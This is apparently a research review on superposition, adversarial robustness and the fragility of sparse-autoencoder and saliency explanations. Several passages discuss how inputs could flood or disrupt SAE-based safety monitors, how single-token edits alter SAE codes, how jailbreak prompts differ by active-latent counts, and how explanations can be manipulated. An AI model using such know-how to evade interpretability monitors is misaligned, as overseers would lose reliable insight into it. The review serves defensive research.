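The oldest rival explanation is local linearity, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015. Near any given picture, a network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so if the weights are similar in size, changing every value slightly in the direction that raises a score has about 3,072 times the effect of changing one. If the directions were random, the effect would typically be about 55 times as large. The arithmetic is the same as for interference, but local linearity doesn't require features to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible, because they think linearity allows small changes to add up and overlap determines which directions the network is sensitive to.

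Ilyas and colleagues argued for another explanation in 2019, that pictures contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the right label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they trained a model on pictures altered to resemble a wrong class and labelled with that class. The model went on to classify ordinary pictures correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that interference would produce the same result, because an attack that exploits overlap between features activates features that are useful in their own right.

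The two explanations imply different results for a model with enough dimensions to keep all its features perpendicular. The model should be robust if interference is to blame, but if the fragile patterns are in the data, it should remain vulnerable for as long as it relies on them. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task cannot settle which is right, since the only patterns in its data are the ones that define the correct answer. Experiments on real images could, but Gorton and Lewis note that there is no known way to set the amount of superposition in a real network.

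A third group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to compression in general. *Trust but Verify* (2019) argued that fragility is unavoidable once a classifier compresses its input, because a small change in a high-dimensional image can move the compressed version across a decision boundary. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is part of later work on networks whose weight matrices have low rank and may therefore amplify some directions far more than others. The three-class example shows what overlap adds to this explanation. Both versions compress three classes into the same plane, but the best attack relies on class 3 in only one of them.

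### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training means including attacked examples in a model's training data. If interference causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce interference. Elhage and colleagues had found that it did, although eliminating superposition took perturbations 80 per cent as long as the input. Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs and their usual 10 per cent limit on perturbations. The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the one pair of networks they compared in detail, features in the robust network overlapped about half as much on average as those in the ordinary one, and attacked inputs no longer activated large groups of interfering features. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the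 arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

The drop in superposition may be a side effect, though. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested the same kind of toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The weak features represented the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, including levels at which ordinary training kept all 100. On this reading, the network becomes robust by dropping fragile features, and superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

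The design makes that outcome hard to avoid. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, which never exceed 0.2. The attacker's budget is a fraction of the whole input's length, and it comes to roughly 1. A single perturbation can therefore swamp any weak feature, whether or not it overlaps with others, and the network loses little by dropping the weak features.

In real networks, nobody knows the true features, so researchers use a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs. They argue that more superposition should raise this error, because the SAE then has more features to learn and more chances to confuse them. They trained SAEs on several versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had been made robust to attacks of different strengths. At any given L0, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and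 Lewis say they cannot think of any change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error. Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones.

One possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates most of the variation in activations in fewer directions. An SAE with a fixed number of latents would then reconstruct the activations more easily, however much the features overlap. Overlap might increase, since Stevinson and colleagues saw more interference when activations occupied fewer dimensions. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested confounds limit what the proxy can show about feature counts and interference.

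Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a more complicated answer. They calculate each SAE latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

F is 100 when a hundred latents are equally active, and close to 1 when one of them dominates. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives an estimate of superposition. In toy networks where this estimate could be checked, it had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the network's weights.

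If superposition causes vulnerability, F should fall whenever adversarial training succeeds. Bereska and colleagues found that it could go either way:

- On image tasks with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 per cent.
- Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost effective features on every task. Those with 512 units gained them, even with ten classes.
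- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose by up to four times in the deepest ones.

They conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one that is short of capacity has to drop some. This could reconcile their ResNet-18 results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish ImageNet's thousand classes, but nobody has tested both measures on the same networks. Some patterns also remain unexplained. On three-class tasks, for instance, moderate adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it.

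However, F counts features and does not measure how much they overlap. A network could store more features but arrange them to interfere less, which would fit Gorton and Lewis's finding that the count alone does not predict robustness. The results of Bereska and colleagues therefore show that robustness does not always require fewer features, but they do not show whether it requires less interference.

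### Language models

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) is the most careful test of adversarial training in a language model. Elimadi started from one copy of GPT-2 Small and trained several versions of it further on the same billion tokens in the same order. One version received ordinary training. The others were also trained to withstand attacks on their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. An attack raised prediction error by 0.36 in the most robust version, compared with 1.64 in the ordinary version. Both remained over 99 per cent accurate on a standard task, choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

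SAEs with the same number of latents and L0 reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65 per cent less error. The difference is small, but the results for three SAEs per model did not overlap. On the name task, the robust model also activated 26 per cent fewer latents. Both results agree with Gorton and Lewis's findings in ResNet18.

These results also have the same weakness as evidence about overlap. Elimadi used a second measure, which doesn't need an SAE: how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. It fell faster in the more robust models. Elimadi takes this to confirm that their representations are simpler, which seems right. But it also means that the variation is concentrated in fewer directions, which could explain the lower SAE error without any change in interference.

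It is unclear how much superposition language models have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact, partly because methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The final layer is an exception. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an openly released model, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using activations of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those tokens must overlap. This overlap may not make the model easier to attack, since overlap in the final layer had little effect on the robustness of the vision transformers. Stevinson and colleagues only conjecture that their mechanism persists in larger models.

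The formula for the best attack does carry over to a linear probe: to move the probe's score, an attacker replaces wₖ − wⱼ with the probe's weight vector. But the formula assumes that every input can change by a small amount, as a pixel can, whereas a token can only be exchanged for another token, which may change many features a great deal at once. Elimadi's attacks avoid this restriction by altering the embeddings directly, so the altered inputs generally don't correspond to any text a user could type. On the other hand, a user who writes the whole prompt doesn't need to keep the changes invisible, and can choose from a far wider range of inputs than an attacker who can only alter each pixel by less than one per cent.

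## Do any real inputs switch on unusually many features?

Some real inputs do switch on unusually many features, but the measured increases are moderate. In the clearest example on text, shuffling the words of ordinary passages more than doubled the average L0 in some layers of a small language model, though fewer than one latent in a hundred was still active. There seems to be no published example of a text that activates a large share of an SAE's dictionary, but few people appear to have looked for one.

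### Three meanings of "dense"

The evidence is easy to misread because "dense" can describe a latent, an input or a vector. A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens. A dense input activates many latents at once, so it has a high L0. A dense vector has its energy (squared length) spread over many coordinates.

Four perpendicular features in four dimensions are enough to show the difference:

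f₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), f₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), f₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), f₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose that only f₁ is on for 99 tokens out of 100, and that all four features are on for the hundredth, always at strength 1. The latent for f₁ is active on every token, so it is as dense as possible. On each of the 99 tokens, L0 is 1, but the activation's energy is spread evenly over all four coordinates. On the hundredth, L0 is 4, the maximum, but the activation is (2, 0, 0, 0), with all its energy in one coordinate.

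Dense latents raise the average L0, because the average over many tokens equals the sum, over all latents, of the share of tokens on which each is active. In the example, this is 1 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.03. But the average doesn't show how high L0 goes on any particular token.

### Dense latents

Many SAEs have latents that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens, and for some time it was unclear whether these were flaws of the training method. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They took an SAE for layer 25 and erased the subspace of its dense latents (all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce) from the model's activations. They then trained a new SAE on what was left.

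The new SAE learned virtually no dense latents. When Sun and colleagues instead erased the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. So the density comes from the model's activations. Dense latents are not necessarily all meaningful features, though, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

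Most of the densest latents come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies both ways along a line. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Some latents in the early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
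- Context latents, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mark whichever topic is current.
- Entropy latents near the end of the model affect how uncertain it is about the next token, with little direct effect on which token it prefers.
- Letter latents, also near the end, raise or lower the chances of tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- One pair reconstructs most of the direction in which activations vary most.

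The context latents are hard to give fixed labels because what they distinguish changes from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and asked a second language model which side of the pair each continuation resembled. The second model was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it had examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. All these categories together account for fewer than half of the dense latents.

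An alarm triggered by high L0 has to allow for dense latents. The 21 letter latents at layer 25 made up 20 per cent of the dense latents there, which implies about 105 in total. Since each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, together they add at least ten to the average L0. How many are active on a given token depends on its position, its part of speech and the model's uncertainty, none of which indicates an attack. The number of dense latents also rises in the last two layers, so a normal count for one layer may be abnormal for another. L0 also stays the same when an activation switches from one side of an antipodal pair to the other, even though the reading reverses.

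One remedy is to give rare latents more weight. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose an "energy score" for an activation x:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

(Energy here does not mean squared length.) The first term is the reconstruction error divided by its median value s on the training data. In the second, zᵢ is the strength of latent i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A latent active half the time gets a weight of zero, one active a tenth of the time gets about 2.2, and one active once in a thousand examples gets about 6.9. Dense latents therefore add little to the score, and those active more than half the time lower it.

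### Tokens with extreme activations

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that can be more than a thousand times as large as the typical activation. They occur at a few tokens, usually the first in the text and in some models an early punctuation mark, and they hardly depend on what the text says.

The same tokens tend to be attention sinks. Attention moves information from one token to another within a model, and each part of the attention mechanism has to divide a fixed total among the tokens so far. Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that models give much of this total to the first few tokens, whatever they mean, apparently because the full total has to be assigned to some tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some of the dense latents they could not explain track attention sinks.

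Having a massive activation is almost the opposite of having many active features. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one of size 1,000 and the rest of size 1. The large coordinate holds 99.6 per cent of the energy. An SAE could reproduce that much with a single latent, so the reconstruction would look excellent even if it missed everything else.

The same activation could also switch on unusually many latents in an SAE that had never learned to handle it. If the encoder's directions were random, an activation without the large coordinate would typically move a latent's score by about 1. The large coordinate alone would move it by about 1,000/64, or 16, up for half of the latents and down for the other half. A large share of the latents would therefore exceed thresholds fitted to ordinary activations.

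An SAE trained on such tokens can learn to ignore the large coordinate, but developers often leave the start-of-text token out of the training data. Some rescale activations instead, as Gao and colleagues did by giving every activation the same length before training. That keeps the large coordinate from dominating the training, but it shrinks the rest of the activation, so genuine features may fall below their thresholds. Either way, readings at these tokens deserve little trust. A monitor can skip them because they occur at predictable places in almost every text.

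Glitch tokens are harder to plan for. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training it, sometimes using different text, so some tokens rarely appear in the training data. A well-known example is a Reddit username that drew bizarre replies from some of OpenAI's models. In 2024, Land and Bartolo published an automatic method for finding such under-trained tokens. The text used to train an SAE probably contains few of them too, so both the model and the SAE are extrapolating. Users can type some of these tokens into a prompt, but how many latents they activate is an open question.

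### L0 on damaged and adversarial inputs

The most direct measurements on text come from Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*. For each layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, they trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on ordinary web text. They then cut other passages into chunks, shuffled the chunks and counted the active latents. Shuffling smaller chunks preserves less of the original meaning. The table gives the average number of active latents per token (L0).

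| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word chunks shuffled | 6-word chunks shuffled | Single words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

L0 hardly changes in the first three layers, probably because they mostly process individual words and their immediate neighbours. It rises most in absolute terms in layer 9 and most in relative terms in layer 11, where it increases by a factor of 2.7. Most of the effect is gone in the last layer.

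An L0 of 149 is a tiny part of the dictionary, but it may still matter in a model as small as Pythia-160m, which has 768 dimensions. In layer 9, shuffling the text raises the compressed-sensing expression k log(m/k) from about 400 to about 760. Because the expression omits a constant, this doesn't show that the readings fail, only that recovering the active features requires many more dimensions for shuffled text.

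L0 alone also can't show whether the extra latents correspond to real features in the model. Suresh and colleagues think the model may be representing many possible interpretations of a passage that makes no sense. Interference may instead be producing false positives, and their plain ReLU SAEs are especially prone to these. Both explanations could be true, and either would cause problems for a monitor.

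The effect was much smaller for images. Shuffling small squares of each picture raised the average L0 in layer 6 of CLIP from 966 to 1,004, or 4 per cent, and most other layers changed by less than 1 per cent. But these SAEs were hardly sparse even on unshuffled images, which on average activated more latents in layer 6 than the layer's 768 dimensions.

Typos are a milder disturbance. In the 2026 paper, Suresh and colleagues trained a toy version of GPT-2 only on simple stories without typos, then put a typo in every word of some new stories. This raised the number of active latents by nearly 30 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model whose training data presumably included plenty of typos, misspelling three-quarters of the words in a set of exam questions raised the number by about 10 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 per cent.

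These figures count the distinct latents that activate anywhere in a text, whereas L0 counts the latents active on a single token. If two tokens activate 50 latents each, the text can use 50 to 100 distinct latents, depending on how many the tokens share. So typos could raise the count for a text by making its tokens share fewer latents, without activating more latents on any one token.

Unfamiliar style raises the energy score, as typos do. On the toy model, the score averaged 528 for ordinary stories, 569 when half the words had typos, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. A threshold set to catch the typos would also catch Shakespeare. That is reasonable for a model trained only on children's stories, but it means the score measures how unfamiliar the text is, and both attackers and honest users can submit unfamiliar text.

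Suresh and colleagues also ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, on Llama 3.1 8B. About 46 per cent succeeded. The successful prompts had a higher L0 at their last token than the unsuccessful ones. A classifier that used only a count of additional latents to distinguish the two groups was right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent for always guessing "unsuccessful".

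The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that the extra latents distract the model from recognising a request it should refuse. Both groups consist of adversarial prompts, so comparing them can't show whether jailbreaks have a higher L0 than ordinary requests. By the last token of the prompt, the model's activations may also already reflect whether it will comply. If preparing a refusal uses fewer features than preparing a full answer, L0 could be higher after a successful jailbreak without having caused it. The researchers also report that successful prompts activated 10.2 of the 100 latents most correlated with success, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones, but much of that gap results from selecting the latents for that correlation.

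Beyond the toy networks and Gorton and Lewis's image classifier, there is little evidence on how deliberately altered images affect L0. In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues compare 10,000 clean images with attacked versions of the same images in CLIP, using SAEs with 49,152 latents. They plot how many latents are active at several layers, using both a strict and a loose activity threshold, with random noise as a control. They call these plots preliminary, give no averages, and don't say whether attacked images activate more or fewer latents.

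Neither paper by Suresh and colleagues covers adversarial suffixes, the strings of near-gibberish that a search algorithm appends to a prompt, or L0 in very long contexts. Search can find text that has a chosen effect on an SAE. *ContextBench* (2025) compares methods for rewriting text so that it stays fluent but strongly activates one particular latent. For one latent with a misleading description, the search found inputs that worked, while a language model that relied on the description did not. But success at activating one latent is little evidence that a search could activate thousands at once.

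### Harder inputs and more concentrated activations

If unfamiliar inputs always made activations more crowded, flooding would just be an extreme case of an ordinary effect. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found something that seems to point the other way. They looked at the last token of a prompt in a model's final layer and measured how much of the energy lies in the largest coordinates:

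S = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k per cent of coordinates) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates)

With k = 10, S would be 10 per cent if the energy were spread perfectly evenly, and about 44 per cent if the coordinates followed a bell curve. A higher value means a more concentrated vector, which Jin and colleagues call sparser. They made tasks harder in four ways, and S rose each time:

- **Reasoning:** On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, the correlation between difficulty and each of three measures of concentration was stronger than 0.89.
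- **Wrong answers:** Adding five or ten plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that already had ten options raised S in nearly all of 14 subjects.
- **Conflicting information:** When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training, the share of energy in the top 10 per cent of coordinates rose by about five percentage points.
- **Length:** S was higher for longer contexts, in a comparison that ran from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

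The effect is less dependable than the correlation of 0.89 suggests. Jin and colleagues say the effect is noisy for individual inputs and clear only across whole datasets. They tested 10,000 randomly chosen problems from a second mathematics collection and report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but in a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such a p-value. Somebody could therefore use concentration to tell which of two large sets of problems is harder, but it would be a poor guide to the difficulty of a single prompt.

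They explain the pattern by familiarity. In a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts, the energy first became more concentrated as the model picked out useful features, then spread out again as it mastered the material. The energy would spread out less in that later stage for unfamiliar inputs. The differences in the trained model were slight, however, with the top 10 per cent of coordinates holding 45.7 per cent of the energy for memorised facts and 46.2 per cent for the hardest questions.

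None of this work measures L0 or uses adversarial inputs. As the four-dimensional example shows, switching on more features can concentrate the energy in fewer coordinates. Jin and colleagues saw the clearest change in the final layer and little in the middle ones, whereas shuffling words raised L0 most in layers 9 to 11 of 12 and much less in the last. A difficult prompt could plausibly produce both effects. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that a strange input will switch on unusually many features wherever a monitor checks.

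### Why flooding may be difficult

Some vectors can activate thousands of an SAE's latents. In an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan, a researcher at Apollo Research, mentions feeding random directions into an SAE. They activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents, most often about 30. Stefan calls the result messy and doubts that it makes sense to use the encoder this way, since the model wouldn't normally produce a random direction. The difficulty for an attacker is finding an input that makes the model produce a vector that activates so many latents.

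The main experiment in the report suggests that models dampen small disturbances. Stefan ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token pieces of web text, took the last token's activation at an early layer, and rotated it towards a random point while keeping its length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat region called an activation plateau. When the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and pattern of variation as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

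Stefan's explanation is that a model with overlapping features has to correct for interference constantly. A random disturbance spreads over so many features that each one changes only a little. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a 40-degree rotation in a completely random direction would typically add only about 2 per cent of the activation's length to any one feature's reading. If later layers remove changes of that size, weak false features will disappear before they can activate others, and an input that disturbs many features slightly will not switch on a large number of features in later layers.

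The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Stefan warns that the plateaus could have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on any vector unlike its usual ones. The disturbances were also random rather than chosen by an attacker. Rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than rotating it towards a random point, which would fit the idea that concentrating a change in fewer features overcomes the correction. But Stefan lost confidence in that comparison in September 2024, after further work suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

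A plateau also protects the model's output more than it protects an interpretability tool. An SAE or probe attached to the disturbed layer reads the activation before later layers can correct it, so its reading could change a great deal while the model's predictions stay the same.

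## How much can a small change of input alter an explanation?

Image classifiers provided the first clear cases of an explanation changing while the model's answer stayed the same. The explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to the answer. The simplest kind measures, for each pixel, how much the answer's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

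Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), altered pictures very slightly without changing the predicted label, and the areas highlighted by the explanation moved to places that a person would not consider important. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), an ordinary adversarial example pushes a picture across the boundary between two labels, while an attack on the explanation moves it along the boundary.

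Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, traced the problem to curvature. Let f(x) be the score and g its gradient, the list of slopes that makes up the saliency map. After a small change δ, the score and the map become approximately

f(x) + g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ  and  g + Hδ

where H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slopes themselves change. If δ is at right angles to g, the term g · δ is zero and the score hardly moves. The map still changes by Hδ, which is large wherever the surface curves sharply.

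If a model scores a two-pixel image as f = x₁ + 50x₂², the slopes at (0, 0) are (1, 0), so the second pixel looks irrelevant. Raising x₂ to 0.02 adds only 0.02 to the score, but the slopes become (1, 2), and the second pixel now looks twice as important as the first. Dombrowski and colleagues used the curvature to derive an upper limit on how much an explanation map can change. One of their remedies is to smooth the sharp corners that ReLUs create.

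The altered maps still show the correct slopes. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that fragile maps do not prove the methods are broken. It is a mistake, though, to treat the slopes at one point as the reason for the answer.

Whoever controls a model can also mislead people about how it works. Feature visualisation produces an artificial picture that activates one part of a network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks for which these pictures were unrelated to how the networks process natural images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a model's owner can freely choose the model's gradients in directions in which real data never vary.

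Some defences help. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a form of adversarial training that made saliency maps for handwritten digits much more stable with little loss of accuracy. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks that resist ordinary attacks also tend to have clearer maps. But newer models remain vulnerable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) includes a picture altered so that CLIP's heatmap shifts to the ground while its prediction remains "bench".

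### Changing one token

An SAE's code is a different kind of explanation because it describes an activation, not the slope of an output. Li and colleagues tested how much changing one token could alter this code, using JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and TopK SAEs for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

The texts came from four datasets, each with two contrasting groups: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and statements about the arts and about science. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, the researchers chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, one from each group. They then changed one text in each pair by replacing a single token or adding one at the end. They tried every position and averaged the results, so a change at the most damaging position could have a larger effect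 than the averages they reported.

After each text they added the words "The previous sentence is about" and gave the SAE the activation at the last token. They compared two codes z and z′ by their overlap:

overlap = (number of latents in the top k of both z and z′) / k

Here k is the number of latents active on the other text in the pair. If k is 50 and the two codes share 15 of their top 50 latents, the overlap is 30 per cent.

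The most disruptive tokens reduced the overlap to 20 to 30 per cent, about as low as the overlap between unrelated texts. The researchers had selected pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30 per cent (35 per cent for Gemma 2 2B). When the aim was to imitate the other text in the pair, one token could nearly double the overlap with it.

Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off, choosing five for each test. They could change over 60 per cent of the selected latents, and about 90 per cent when they tried to switch them off. Tokens chosen for one model also disturbed the codes of other models, though less strongly. Deeper layers were easier to disturb but harder to steer towards a chosen text.

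### Is the SAE or the model fragile?

In one control, the miss rate of probes on the models' raw activations rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered texts, and in most cases by less than 2. Li and colleagues conclude that the alterations left the model's representation intact and that the SAE is the fragile part.

The control does not support so strong a conclusion. A linear probe's output changes only when the activation moves along the probe's direction. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a shift in a random direction would typically have only about a sixtieth of its length along the probe's direction. The activation could therefore move a long way without changing the probe's classification. The edits were also chosen to disturb the SAE, not the probe. The control does show that the broad category was still readable, which matters for monitors that need only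 that category.

In the other control, swapping one word for a synonym left about 70 per cent of the top latents in place. In both Gemma models, the larger dictionary lost slightly more of them. No synonym switched any of the selected latents on or off. These included the strongest latents for each text, so the changes must have been among weaker ones.

### Why weak latents come and go

An SAE marks each latent as active or inactive, and a tiny change in a latent's score can reverse the result. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps three latents and the top scores are 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 2.99. If the last two latents swap scores, one disappears from the code and the other appears, although no score has changed by more than 0.01.

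Weak latents are especially vulnerable to small changes of input because their scores are close together. If the scores of 131,072 latents followed a bell curve, the strongest two would typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, while neighboring latents around rank 100 would differ by about 0.003. A small disturbance could therefore reorder many of the latents near the cutoff and leave the strongest in place, as in the synonym control. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, but they also crowd together toward the cutoff because far more latents have middling scores than high ones.

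In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether active latents in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 stayed active when the text was paraphrased. They also recorded how far each latent's score was above the cutoff for being active. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1 per cent of latents in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6 per cent in the group farthest from it.

The 94.1 per cent is more than random reordering would produce. If paraphrasing were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, latents at the cutoff would drop out about half the time. A likely explanation is that most of these latents reached the cutoff only because of the original wording, and their scores fell under almost any other wording.

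Latents active on at least half of the samples nearly always survived a paraphrase. Those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent were much less reliable. Raising k, the number of latents allowed to be active, from 32 to 128 cut these rare latents' average chance of survival from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, while the size of the dictionary made little difference. The same increase in k improved reconstruction, so a developer who judged the SAEs by reconstruction error would have chosen the less reliable ones. The unreliability of rare latents is a problem for safety monitoring, because dangerous subjects are rare in ordinary text.

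Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on single tokens but encoded the average of the activations of all the tokens in a text, so their figures may not carry over directly to monitors that process one token at a time. Crowding at the cutoff does not predict reliability across models. The gap at the cutoff was below 0.01 for 74 per cent of examples in Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, and 54 per cent in GPT-2, yet rare latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B survived 93 per cent of the time.

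Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, found even smaller gaps at the cutoff in a one-layer language model, with a median of 0.0001. They then encoded the same activation twice with SAEs that add random noise to the scores before selecting latents. They compared the two selections using the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.075 to 0.29, compared with 0.067 for two random selections. This is an extreme case because the noise was 80 to 540 times the gap. The SAEs also kept 256 of only 2,048 latents, which packs the scores closely together.

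JumpReLU SAEs do not fix the number of active latents, but a small shift can still push a latent above its threshold, and its value then jumps from zero to at least that threshold. Baker and Li also saw noise change L0 in their JumpReLU SAEs.

Some of the changes Li and colleagues found were too large to be explained by latents crossing a nearby threshold. In one example, replacing "bounce" with "estate" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" moved a latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9. On a bell curve, those ranks correspond to 1.4 and 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. In another headline, changing one token moved a latent from rank 4 to rank 1,247. These are examples of successful attacks and may not be typical, but both latents started far from the cutoff, so the model's activation must have moved substantially in at least some directions.

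### Newer SAEs and transcoders

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the test on five model families and included transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but reproduces the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. The researchers replaced one word with a synonym, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, and then read the activation at a word that stayed the same.

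The table gives the Jaccard index for the 20 strongest latents, averaged over layers. If two sentences share 16 of their 20 strongest latents, the index is 16/24, or 0.67.

| Model | Tool | One synonym | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.44 |
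| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The instability extends beyond the SAEs that Li and colleagues tested, but its size varies widely. Swapping in a synonym left about 17 or 18 of the top 20 latents in place in Gemma 2 2B's SAE, and about 11 in GPT-2's. The falls of 73 and 95 per cent that Ladner and Althoff emphasise come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE. Transcoders were far more stable than SAEs in GPT-2 but less stable in Gemma 2 2B, so neither type is more stable in general. There seems to be no comparable published test of crosscoders, which describe several layers with one set of latents.

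Ladner and Althoff also give a reason not to blame the tools alone. The model itself changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-synonym edits, so a faithful description of its activations should have changed in those cases too.

The researchers' most striking example starts from a sentence about culturing a sample in a laboratory. They change its activation, and all four latents with biological labels drop out of the top eight. They found the changed activation by searching the region between the activations of real paraphrases, but they do not show a sentence that produces it, which makes the example weaker than it looks.

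### Do these measurements exaggerate the problem?

One token can change what a text means. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and the overlap between its SAE code and that of a headline about a runner rose from 27 to 61 per cent. "Defenses" is a common word on the sports pages, so it is reasonable for the code to shift towards sport. Many of the other inserted tokens were programming terms or foreign words, which should also change an accurate code.

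Li and colleagues assume that texts separated by few edits have similar meanings, which is reasonable on average, but their search is designed to find exceptions. The synonym control suggests that roughly 30 points of overlap can be lost without a real change of meaning. The other 40 to 50 points could come from changed meaning, the SAE's weaknesses, or both. Inserting random unrelated words would have helped to separate these causes, but the researchers compared their chosen tokens only with synonyms.

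Overlap is also a strict measure because it ignores how strong each latent is. Suppose a code has 100 active latents and the strongest 20 hold 80 per cent of its energy. If an edit replaces the other 80 with new latents of the same strengths, overlap falls to 20 per cent, but the cosine similarity between the two codes is still 0.8. Overlap also counts a latent as lost when a near-duplicate replaces it, which is more likely in a large dictionary.

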